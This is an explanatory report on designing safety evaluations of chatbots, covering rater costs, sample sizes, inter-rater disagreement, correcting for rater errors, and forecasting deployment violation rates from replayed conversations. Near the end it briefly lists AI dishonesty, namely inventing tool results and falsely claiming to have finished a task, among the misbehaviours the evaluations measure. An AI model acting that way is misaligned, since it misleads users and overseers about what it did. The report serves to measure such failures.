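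For long conversations, suppose clinicians earn $70 an hour and take 20 minutes to rate each conversation, including the form. Thirty clinicians each receive six hours of training. Repeated items to check their consistency add 5% to the rating time, and paid breaks and support add 10%. The developer hires them directly, so it pays no platform fee. With three ratings per conversation, a fifth need another 20 minutes from a clinician to settle a dispute.

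The pay and rating times are close to documented figures. The fee, the percentages and the training hours are assumptions.

| Cost of 10,000 outputs (rounded) | Short answers, one rating each | Short answers, three ratings each | Long conversations, one rating each | Long conversations, three ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating time | $6,300 | $18,800 | $233,300 | $700,000 |
| Test questions or repeated items | $600 | $1,900 | $11,700 | $35,000 |
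| Paid breaks and support | $700 | $2,100 | $24,500 | $73,500 |
| Training | $1,200 | $1,200 | $12,600 | $12,600 |
| Adjudication | none | $3,300 | none | $46,700 |
| Platform fee | $2,600 | $7,200 | none | none |
| **Total** | **$11,400** | **$34,400** | **$282,100** | **$867,800** |
| Cost per label | $1.14 | $3.44 | $28 | $87 |

With one rating each, the long conversations cost about 25 times as much as the short answers. Clinicians take eight times as long and earn nearly five times as much per hour, though the platform fee on the cheaper work narrows the gap slightly. The sampling error is the same if the violation rates are the same.

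On these assumptions, $5 per judgment is too high for a short answer and far too low for a clinician reading a long conversation. It would pay for 20 minutes of a generalist's time, or about four minutes of a clinician's.

The totals are most sensitive to rating time. If generalists took five minutes per answer instead of 2.5, the cheapest evaluation would cost about $21,200. Timing raters on a pilot of 100 outputs would probably improve the budget estimate more than further research into pay rates.

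### Weeks as well as dollars

A developer preparing a release may care more about how long the ratings take than how much they cost. Twenty generalists working 20 hours a week could give each of 10,000 short answers one rating in a little over a week, or three ratings in about four weeks. Clinicians usually have less time because they also see patients. If 30 of them each gave five hours a week, rating each long conversation once would take about 26 weeks, and rating each three times would take about a year and a half. The developer could hire more clinicians, but each would need training.

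Recruitment itself can be slow. For *SAFE-Teen*, a study of how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) advertised for clinicians and received over 100 applications. They interviewed 19 people and chose seven after a paid work trial, and five more clinicians joined through earlier collaborations. The group then revised the scoring criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring.

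Raters also need time to agree on what the criteria mean. In a pilot for *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), three annotators with psychology backgrounds rated 50 dialogues. They continued the pilot until their kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) reached 0.75. The formal evaluation then took two weeks, and agreement fell to 0.61.

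Working faster may reduce accuracy. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding relevant documents and images, recommended that annotators do no more than ten questions a day to keep the workload manageable. Each annotator had around 50 questions that took about ten minutes each, roughly a day's work in total, but annotation and validation took three months.

An automated judge removes most of the wait for labels. In *JHealthBench-L*, a language model running on the researchers' own hardware made about 7,300 judgments an hour, but people first had to write and review the criteria.

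### OpenAI's study with clinicians

OpenAI's October 2025 study is unusually informative for a major developer because it gives the number of responses that experts reviewed. It accompanied an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that was meant to improve answers to people in mental distress. The company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed, but not all rated responses; some wrote ideal answers or advised on policy.

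The psychiatrists and psychologists who rated answers compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o in three areas. The sample sizes for these areas add up to 1,814. OpenAI says the experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so the sample sizes probably include responses from both models.

OpenAI reports only percentage reductions, without confidence intervals or underlying rates. The table below adds rough intervals, calculated by assuming that 40% of GPT-4o's answers were undesired, that each sample was split evenly between the two models, and that the responses were independent. The last column comes from separate tests, each with more than 1,000 conversations, in which an automated grader compared the update with the previous version of GPT-5.

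| Area | Responses reviewed | Fall in undesired answers, against GPT-4o | Rough 95% interval for the fall | Automated compliance score, previous GPT-5 to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies | 677 | 39% | 23% to 51% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 38% to 63% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 24% to 56% | 50% to 97% |

If 40% is about right, chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the three improvements. But the intervals overlap a good deal, so the study doesn't show that the model improved more on suicide than on emotional reliance.

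The missing rates make a large difference. If only 10% of GPT-4o's answers on mental health emergencies had been undesired, the interval would run from a 64% fall to a 3% rise, and the result would no longer be statistically significant. A rate that low seems unlikely, since OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw out bad answers. But readers have to guess the rate, and reporting it would have taken only one more number for each area.

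The clinicians and the automated grader also differ on where the update helped most. The clinicians found the largest improvement on self-harm and suicide. The automated scores imply the smallest improvement there, with failures falling by about 61%, compared with 89% on mental health emergencies and 94% on emotional reliance. Both findings can be correct, because the comparisons used different older models, different conversations and possibly different standards. However, neither set of results can substitute for the other.

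OpenAI describes the experts' agreement, 71% to 77%, as fair reliability. The company does not say how many clinicians rated each response, so the total number of ratings for the 1,814 responses is unknown. OpenAI's system card addendum, published the same day, covers many more kinds of harmful content, from hate speech to extremism, but automated graders produced all of its safety scores.

The study was large enough for its purpose, which was to test whether a big change in behaviour on hard cases was real. With about 340 responses per model and a starting violation rate of 40%, it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 30%. The same sample would be poorly suited to detecting regressions in a model that rarely fails. With a starting rate of 2%, the study would have had the same chance of detecting a rise only if the rate had climbed above 6%.

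### Sizes of other published evaluations

Among published human evaluations, 10,000 rated outputs is unusually many. Most have between about a hundred and a few thousand.

Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper describes an early large evaluation. Three human raters judged each model's responses to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, for a total of about 6,000 ratings per model, and a majority vote decided each result. At a violation rate of 2%, 2,000 outputs give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, and a comparison of two models would reliably detect a difference between 2% and about 3.5%. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper describes internal safety benchmarks with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, though the number of human labels may differ.

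The same caution applies to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and a practice set of the same size. Two contracted companies supplied human labels for a sample of responses to the practice prompts. Three raters judged each response, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons used these labels to train a group of automated judges, which grade the systems under test. People rate only a small share of responses, to check the automated judges.

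At the prices estimated above, three human ratings for each of the 12,000 responses would cost about $41,000 per system tested. Ghosh and colleagues say that human evaluation usually gives the most reliable verdicts but is hard to scale and to repeat consistently. The improvements they would like to make include more ratings per response, clearer guidelines and more frequent discussions with annotators, all of which would raise the cost of a label.

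AILuminate's large prompt set is useful because a system earns the top grade only if at most 0.1% of its responses break the policy, which is 12 out of 12,000. Exactly 12 violations would give a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.17%, so sampling error alone leaves real doubt about whether such a system's true violation rate is within the limit. For a single hazard, the limit is one violation in 1,000 responses. Ghosh and colleagues consider the automated judges' mistakes a larger source of error than the choice of prompts.

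Several recent studies of mental health conversations use a small human-rated sample to support a much larger automated one. Mock and colleagues had clinicians rate 30 conversations to calibrate an automated judge, which then scored 32,555 simulated conversations. Having one clinician read all 32,555 would cost roughly $890,000 at the prices above. Vowels and colleagues had clinicians rate 151 transcripts and then used an automated judge for 125 model configurations, each tested on 200 cases. The clinicians' time for the 478 human ratings would cost only about $11,000.

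Other studies use larger human samples with less expensive raters. *IndicSafe* (2026) tests models in South Asian languages, and 18 bilingual annotators labelled a 5% sample of 3,000 outputs. More than one person rated some of these, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), one trained annotator read each of 2,123 conversations with AI companions. By contrast, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate all 360 responses and found that the psychiatrists agreed poorly.

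A safety evaluation can collect many ratings of only a few model outputs. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators paid $12 an hour judged each item. The benchmark had 20 items of each of four types in 13 language settings, for a total of 1,040 items and 10,400 ratings. Three of the four types were user queries, so only 260 items were model responses, 20 for each language. If all 20 responses in one language had been safe, the violation rate in that language could still have been as high as 14%.

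| Study | Outputs rated by people | Ratings per output | Raters | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 | One, more for a subset | Bilingual annotators | Kappa of 0.64 between people and automated judge |
| *AICompanionBench* | 2,123 | One | Trained annotator | Not measurable between people with one rating each |
| OpenAI | 1,814 | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 71% to 77% |
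| Jafari and colleagues | 360 | Three | Psychiatrists | Intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30 |
| *BabelSafe* | 260 | Ten | Native speakers | 72.6% of ratings matched the benchmark's labels |
| Vowels and colleagues | 151 | At least three | Clinicians, some in training | 89.4% on individual items |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 | Three | Licensed clinicians | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (0.71 to 0.82) |

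The last column can't be read as a ranking, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the statistics aren't equivalent. Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation compare agreement with some baseline, while the percentages do not. None of the figures measures sampling error, which would remain even if the raters agreed perfectly.

Most of these studies used people to check an automated judge, and a few hundred outputs can be enough for that. Bentley and colleagues' 90 conversations were enough to show that clinicians applied the criteria fairly consistently, with an interval of about 0.05 either side of the estimate. But each of the three chatbots had only 30 conversations, which is a weak basis for comparing them. If one chatbot behaved harmfully in 24% of conversations, another would have to do so in about 57% for the comparison to have 80% power. The 90 conversations also came from only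 ten simulated users, so they provide less information than 90 independent ones would.

Small samples are even less useful when violations are rare. Jafari and colleagues' 360 responses came from four models, 90 from each. A model with a violation rate of 2% would have a 16% chance of producing no violations in 90 responses. A simple random sample of 3,000 outputs, the size of *IndicSafe*, would measure an overall rate of 2% to within half a percentage point. But *IndicSafe* divides its outputs among many languages, harm categories and models, so the rate for any one of them is much less certain.

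Developers may run larger human evaluations than they publish, so these studies are an imperfect guide to testing before a release. Still, no study in the table covers even a third of 10,000 outputs, and the studies with the most expensive raters are among the smallest. With $282,100, a developer could buy one clinician rating for each of 10,000 long conversations, or three for each of about 3,200.

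## How many people should rate each output

A budget of 10,000 ratings can cover 10,000 outputs with one rating each, about 3,300 with three, or 1,000 with ten. One rating per output usually gives the most precise estimate of the average violation rate, provided that enough people share the work. But when violations are rare, even careful raters make enough mistakes to distort the estimate, and it becomes worth paying for a second rating on some outputs.

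### Dividing a fixed number of ratings

Suppose evaluators draw N outputs at random and collect K ratings of each, every one from a different person. Some outputs are worse than others, so the share of people who would flag an output as a violation varies between outputs. This is the between-output variance. People also disagree about the same output, which is the within-output variance. The variance of the average rating is

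between-output variance / N + within-output variance / (NK)

Rating more outputs shrinks both terms, but collecting more ratings per output shrinks only the second. If the budget fixes the total number of ratings, NK, raising K means rating fewer outputs, which makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged. One rating per output therefore gives the lowest variance.

For example, suppose raters flag 2% of outputs on average and half of the variance in ratings is between outputs. With 10,000 ratings in total, the margin of error is 0.27 percentage points at one rating per output, 0.39 at three and 0.64 at ten. The margin grows because a second rating of an output partly repeats the first, which is the same design effect as running one prompt several times.

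The two variances add up to p(1 − p), the variance in the earlier sample-size formula. That formula therefore already accounts for random disagreement between raters, as long as each output gets one rating.

Extra ratings per output make more sense when outputs are expensive. If a new output costs c times as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per output is √(c × within-output variance / between-output variance). For example, if the variances are equal and a new output costs as much as four ratings, the best number is two. Generating an answer with a model costs almost nothing, so the cost of outputs matters mainly when experts have to write the prompts.

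*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much a second rating adds. It used three sets of conversations that people had labelled for emotion, and the task was to predict a panel's votes on an item after seeing some of them. In two of the datasets, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by about 0.58 nats (a unit of information), while the second reduced it by only 0.22 in one and 0.18 in the other. In simulations with fixed budgets, spreading votes across items beat concentrating them in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them significantly.

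### When the same few people rate everything

The formula assumes a new person for every rating. In a real evaluation, 20 people might produce all 10,000 ratings. A strict rater flags more than a lenient one throughout, so these differences do not average out as the number of outputs grows. If R raters share the work equally, the variance has a third term:

between-rater variance / R

Suppose the raters' individual flag rates vary around the 2% average with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If three people share the 10,000 outputs, the margin of error is about 1.2 points instead of 0.27. With 20 people it is about 0.5 points, and with 100 people it is 0.34. Having each of the three people rate all 10,000 outputs would triple the cost and still leave the margin at about 1.2 points.

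The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed far more than this, even after a 90-minute calibration session. Among other things, they scored how clearly each response acknowledged the limits of an AI system, on a scale from 1 to 5. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another used only 3, 4 and 5. If any score below 3 counted as a violation, the violation rate would be at least 92% according to the first psychiatrist and zero according to the second, and rating more responses would not close that gap.

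Rater effects do less harm in a comparison between two versions of a model. A strict rater is likely to be strict with both versions, so most of the effect cancels if the same people rate both.

### Experiments on translation, toxicity and safety

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested these choices on machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese ones. Three people rated every translation, which gave nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and counted how often a repeat study ranked systems the same way wherever the first had found a significant difference.

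Riley and colleagues found that studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Giving every system's translation of a document to the same rater also improved stability, roughly doubling it for English–German compared with no grouping. The researchers note that the best number of ratings per document depends on whether raters or documents are the larger source of noise. Their raters were experts familiar with the task, and the study concerned rankings, not absolute scores.

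Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*, that more ratings per item are often a better use of money than more items. They simulated budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 ratings per item. To make the simulation realistic, they fitted it to existing datasets. One has 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, and another, D3code, has 4,554 items rated for offensiveness in 21 countries. A third, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), has 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people.

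The simulation compared two models that label text, as a toxicity classifier does. Model A's labels for each item followed the same distribution as people's ratings, and model B's followed that distribution with some noise added. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could detect that A was better.

They measured success in several ways, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common label matches the most common human rating. Total variation compares the full distribution of the model's labels with that of the human ratings. The table gives results for 30% noise.

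| Dataset | Smallest budget, accuracy | Best ratings per item, accuracy | Smallest budget, total variation | Best ratings per item, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

About 1,000 ratings in total were enough on every dataset for at least one measure, usually with more than ten ratings per item. But the best number of ratings per item also depended on the statistical method. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value, the best number for total variation fell to between five and seven on these three datasets.

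The small budgets would not be enough to find rare violations. Five hundred ratings at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. Six were enough in the simulation because the noise made model B slightly worse on every item, so measuring any few items closely could reveal the difference. A new version of a chatbot might fail on one extra output in 200, and six outputs would most likely include none of those failures. Pandita and colleagues also had no budget to test their results on newly collected ratings.

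*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with ratings on a numerical scale. As many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile when the measure was the average distance between a model's scores and people's, but adding items helped more when the measure was the number of items on which one model came closer to people's scores than the other. Both this study and *Forest vs Tree* treated the ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many items.

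*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, corrects that by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. On the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, when the metric was the average difference between the two spreads of ratings, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

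The effect was larger when the two models were more alike. With 20% noise, the test on DICES could detect the difference in accuracy with 25,000 ratings if it treated the ratings as independent, but even 50,000 were not enough when the simulation tracked individual raters. This is expected from the between-rater term, because sampling more conversations does not reduce it.

### Averages, majorities and the spread of opinion

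These studies estimate different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Riley and colleagues wanted an average score for each translation system. Errors on individual documents average out, so each document needs only one rating. Total variation requires a separate estimate of opinion on each item, which ratings of other items can't supply. If half of all people would flag an output, the share of raters who flag it has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100.

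Korn and Welty (2026), summarising *Forest vs Tree* in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion. The advice about items does not always hold, since accuracy on DICES in the follow-up study was best with 40 ratings per conversation rather than one.

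The result of a majority vote depends on the number of raters. Suppose a third of all people would flag each output in some group. With one rating per output, the reported violation rate is 33%. A majority of three raters flags 26% of the outputs, and a majority of 25 flags only 4%. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things. A developer that changes the number of raters between releases could therefore report a fall in violations when the model has not changed.

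For most releases, the goal is to estimate how often outputs violate a written policy, which favours rating many outputs once each. The important exception is when raters are often wrong.

### Rater mistakes when violations are rare

Suppose 1% of outputs break the policy, and each rater catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 are violations and 9,900 are safe. With one rating per output, the raters flag 80 of the violations and 198 of the safe outputs, so the reported rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. About seven in ten flags are false alarms, even though the raters judge about 98% of outputs correctly.

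If three people rate each output independently, their majority catches 90% of violations (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³) and wrongly flags 0.12% of safe outputs (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³). The reported rate is 1.0%, which is close to the true rate partly by luck, because the 10 violations that the majority misses almost cancel its 12 false alarms. If the true rate were 0.1%, majority ratings would give about 0.2% and single ratings 2.1%.

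Evaluators can collect two ratings per output and ask a third person only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority labels as collecting three ratings for every output, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. For 10,000 outputs, it takes about 20,400 ratings instead of 30,000, which cuts the cost by about a third.

A cheaper method is to collect one rating of every output, then two more for each output the first rater flagged. Here the first raters flag 278 outputs, so the second round adds 556 ratings. For short chat answers at the prices estimated earlier, the second round would cost roughly $550, compared with about $20,000 for two more ratings of every output.

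The last column below shows how many ratings of each version evaluators would need for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true rate from 1% to 2%. With error-free labels, they would need about 2,300.

| Method | Reported rate (true rate 1%) | Violations missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Ratings for 10,000 outputs | Ratings per version to detect a rise from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
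| One rating each | 2.8% | 20 | 198 | 10,000 | 7,900 |
| Three ratings each, majority | 1.0% | 10 | 12 | 30,000 | 8,500 |
| Two ratings each, a third if they disagree | 1.0% | 10 | 12 | 20,400 | 5,800 |
| One rating each, two more if flagged | 0.85% | 23 | 8 | 10,600 | 3,400 |

For comparing two versions, rating every output three times is no more efficient than rating each once. The extra ratings make each label much more reliable, but the same budget covers only a third as many outputs. Re-rating only the flagged outputs is far cheaper than either, because it removes nearly all the false alarms and adds almost no cost for outputs that are obviously safe.

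Its weakness is that no second rater checks the violations the first rater misses. In this example, the first raters miss 20 violations, and raters in the second round wrongly clear about three more. If each rater caught only half of the violations, the reported rate would be about 0.45%, less than half the true rate.

Evaluators can look for missed violations by re-rating a random sample of the unflagged outputs, but only about one in 490 of those is a violation here, so a sample of 500 would contain about one on average. Missed violations matter less when comparing two versions if raters miss the same share in both, but raters may miss a larger share in the new version if its violations are subtler.

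These calculations also assume that raters make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Suppose the 2% false-alarm rate comes entirely from 4% of safe outputs that look harmful, and that half of all raters would flag each of these. A majority of three would also flag half of them, so the false-alarm rate would stay at 2% and the reported rate would be 2.9%, no better than with single ratings. For outputs like these, a clearer policy or a better-informed rater would help more than another vote.

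### Correcting the rate for known mistakes

If evaluators know how often their raters are wrong, they can correct the reported rate arithmetically. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from disease screening. It uses the raters' sensitivity, the share of violations they flag, and their specificity, the share of safe outputs they pass:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

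In the example, the correction gives (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 1%, which is the true rate.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs whose correct labels they know, perhaps because a panel of experts has settled them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting variance for automated judges, and the same algebra applies to people. Write p for the reported rate in n outputs, θ for the corrected rate, and q₁ and q₀ for sensitivity and specificity. If the evaluators estimate q₁ from m₁ known violations and q₀ from m₀ known safe outputs, then the variance of θ is approximately

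[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

If the evaluators knew the raters' error rates exactly, the corrected violation rate from 10,000 outputs would be 1%, with a margin of about 0.4 percentage points. If they estimated the error rates from 100 known violations and 500 known safe outputs, the margin would be 1.6 points, and the interval would include zero. More than 90% of the variance in the second case comes from the specificity estimate, because when nearly all outputs are safe, a small error in estimating how often raters flag safe outputs has a large effect on the corrected rate.

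Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the known outputs between safe outputs and violations. In this example, the best ratio is about 35 safe outputs for every violation. Even with that ratio, reducing the margin to half a point would take about 17,500 known safe outputs. Anyone who could get that many error-free labels would do better to label a fresh random sample of about 1,500 outputs, which would give the same margin without any correction.

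The correction is therefore most useful if evaluators can measure the error rates once and use them in many evaluations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that the rates can in principle be reused if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model's outputs. That is doubtful for human raters. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about some models and criteria than others, so the researchers warn against applying one model's reliability figures to another.

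The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the reported rate is below the false-alarm rate. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, it would happen in about 29% of samples of 10,000, even if the error rates were known exactly. Evaluators can report zero instead, but should also give the upper end of the interval.

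When raters are less accurate, the denominator is smaller, and dividing by it enlarges any error in the numerator more. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the denominator is 0.78, which makes errors about 28% larger. If raters caught half of the violations and wrongly flagged 10% of safe outputs, the denominator would be 0.4, which would make errors two and a half times as large.

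The correction also cannot recover violations when no outputs are flagged. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported no defects in one batch of conversations, so the corrected rate was zero or less, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The same would happen with human raters who all missed the same kind of violation.

Re-rating and correction work well together because a second round of rating removes most false alarms, leaving much less for the formula to correct. The evaluators then need the error rates of the whole two-stage procedure, not those of a single rater.

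### Is disagreement noise or information?

The correction assumes that every output has a correct label that raters sometimes fail to give. Many researchers reject this assumption for safety judgments, and DICES is the main dataset they use to test it. It contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. All 123 raters, who lived in the United States, judged the final reply in every conversation on 16 safety questions. Aroyo and colleagues recruited similar numbers of raters from different age and ethnic groups to compare the groups' judgments.

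The raters took a median of two minutes per conversation. At $15 an hour, the 43,050 ratings would cost about $21,500, or around $60 per conversation. The same money would buy one rating for each of 43,050 conversations, which would give a far more precise average but not the detailed picture of opinion on each conversation that DICES provides.

Some of the disagreement was noise. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but the remaining 104 still disagreed widely. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

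Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts' violation rate was therefore 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's. With 104 raters per conversation, neither chance nor a shortage of ratings can explain a gap that large.

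*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes. It fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared those rules with ones fitted to the experts' labels. An example of such a rule is "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject".

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. This is ordinary error, and better instructions or training would reduce it.

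Other raters had found gaps in the policy. Some thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark, and some objected when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues found that the policy did not clearly settle either case. The developer has to decide whether such replies are acceptable, and a majority vote would leave that decision to whoever happened to be rating.

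Some differences between raters seemed to reflect their values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before talking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age causes such differences, and they note that unclear policy and conflicting values are often hard to separate. Aroyo and colleagues also say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from error.

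Jafari and colleagues' interviews show how hard it is to separate them. The psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2 wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, and argue that an average of the two scores represents neither expert's judgment. A developer could still write one of the two requirements into its policy so that both psychiatrists measure the same thing, though this would not settle which of them is right.

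Researchers who see disagreement as information often want more raters per output. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that demographic characteristics help predict safety ratings, especially in combination. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The paper recommends large and varied pools of raters. It suggests giving each person fewer items and having more people rate each item if money is short.

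This advice suits studies of whom a model's answers offend or harm. Estimating a violation rate under a written policy also benefits from a large and varied pool, because more raters reduce the variance due to differences between raters, but each output can still go to just one of them. A majority vote is a poor way to learn about opinion, because it labels an output "safe" even if 40% of people, including most members of one group, consider it harmful.

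A developer can split its budget between single and repeated ratings. With 10,000 ratings, it could have 7,000 randomly chosen outputs rated once each, and have ten people rate each of 300 outputs where the policy seems unclear. At a violation rate of 2%, the margin of error would rise only from 0.27 to 0.33 percentage points, and the developer would learn which parts of the policy people read differently.

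## Test prompts and real traffic

On a set of difficult prompts about graphic violence, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 violated the content policy 16.9% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the company's automated judge flagged the same kind of content in 13.7 of every 100,000 answers, a rate about 1,200 times lower. Most of the gap presumably comes from the choice of prompts, so a violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it covers. The deployed model may also have had safeguards that the test left out.

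### What each kind of prompt can measure

OpenAI takes its challenging prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so raters find violations quickly. On the self-harm prompts, GPT-5.4 broke the policy 1.3% of the time. That is one violation in every 77 answers, or $385 per violation at $5 a judgment. In real traffic, the automated judge flagged 3.7 answers per 100,000 for self-harm. At that rate, raters would have to read about 27,000 answers to find one violation, which would cost $135,000.

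Comparing versions is also cheaper. The violation rate on hate prompts rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4, and about 450 outputs from each version would be enough to detect a rise of that size with 80% power.

But OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. The table compares them with the rates in real traffic for the same two models, using figures from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI.

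| Category | Violation rate on challenging prompts, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Flagged per 100,000 answers in real traffic, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% to 6.7% | 88.7 to 110.2 |
| Harassment | 19.0% to 21.0% | 56.0 to 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1% to 16.9% | 11.4 to 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% to 3.4% | 7.2 to 12.3 |
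| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 does much worse on graphic violence than on sexual content when tested with the challenging prompts, but in real traffic sexual content is eight times as common as graphic violence. The rate on challenging prompts is about 60 times the rate in real traffic for sexual content and over 1,200 times for graphic violence, so no single factor would convert one rate to the other.

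Test scores can even move in the opposite direction from the real rate. The score for violent wrongdoing got slightly worse on the challenging prompts while the real rate fell by a third. Some of this may be chance, since detecting a rise from 2.1% to 2.9% would take about 6,000 prompts per version. But the choice of prompts also matters. A set built from the failures of older models can't contain many of the situations in which a new model fails for the first time, and developers may already have fixed the failures it does contain. GPT-5.4 had no violations on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, yet its rate in real traffic was only slightly lower than its predecessor's.

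### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A traffic sample would give the deployment rate directly, but a model that has not been released has no traffic. Williams and colleagues get around this by borrowing conversations from the previous model. They call the method deployment simulation, and it works as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
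2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit over the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated judge in each category, and use the share of answers it flags as the forecast of the deployment rate.
5. After release, run the same judges on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all using the versions that reason before answering. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the final answer in each conversation.

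It looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The study counts violations per turn, where a turn is a single answer. A long conversation has many turns, so the chance that it contains a violation is higher than the rate per turn. If every conversation had ten turns and violations were independent, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns would mean that about 37 in 100,000 conversations contained a violation.

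### How good the forecasts were

Developers first want to know which problems will get worse. Nine of the categories also have challenging prompts, which allows 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

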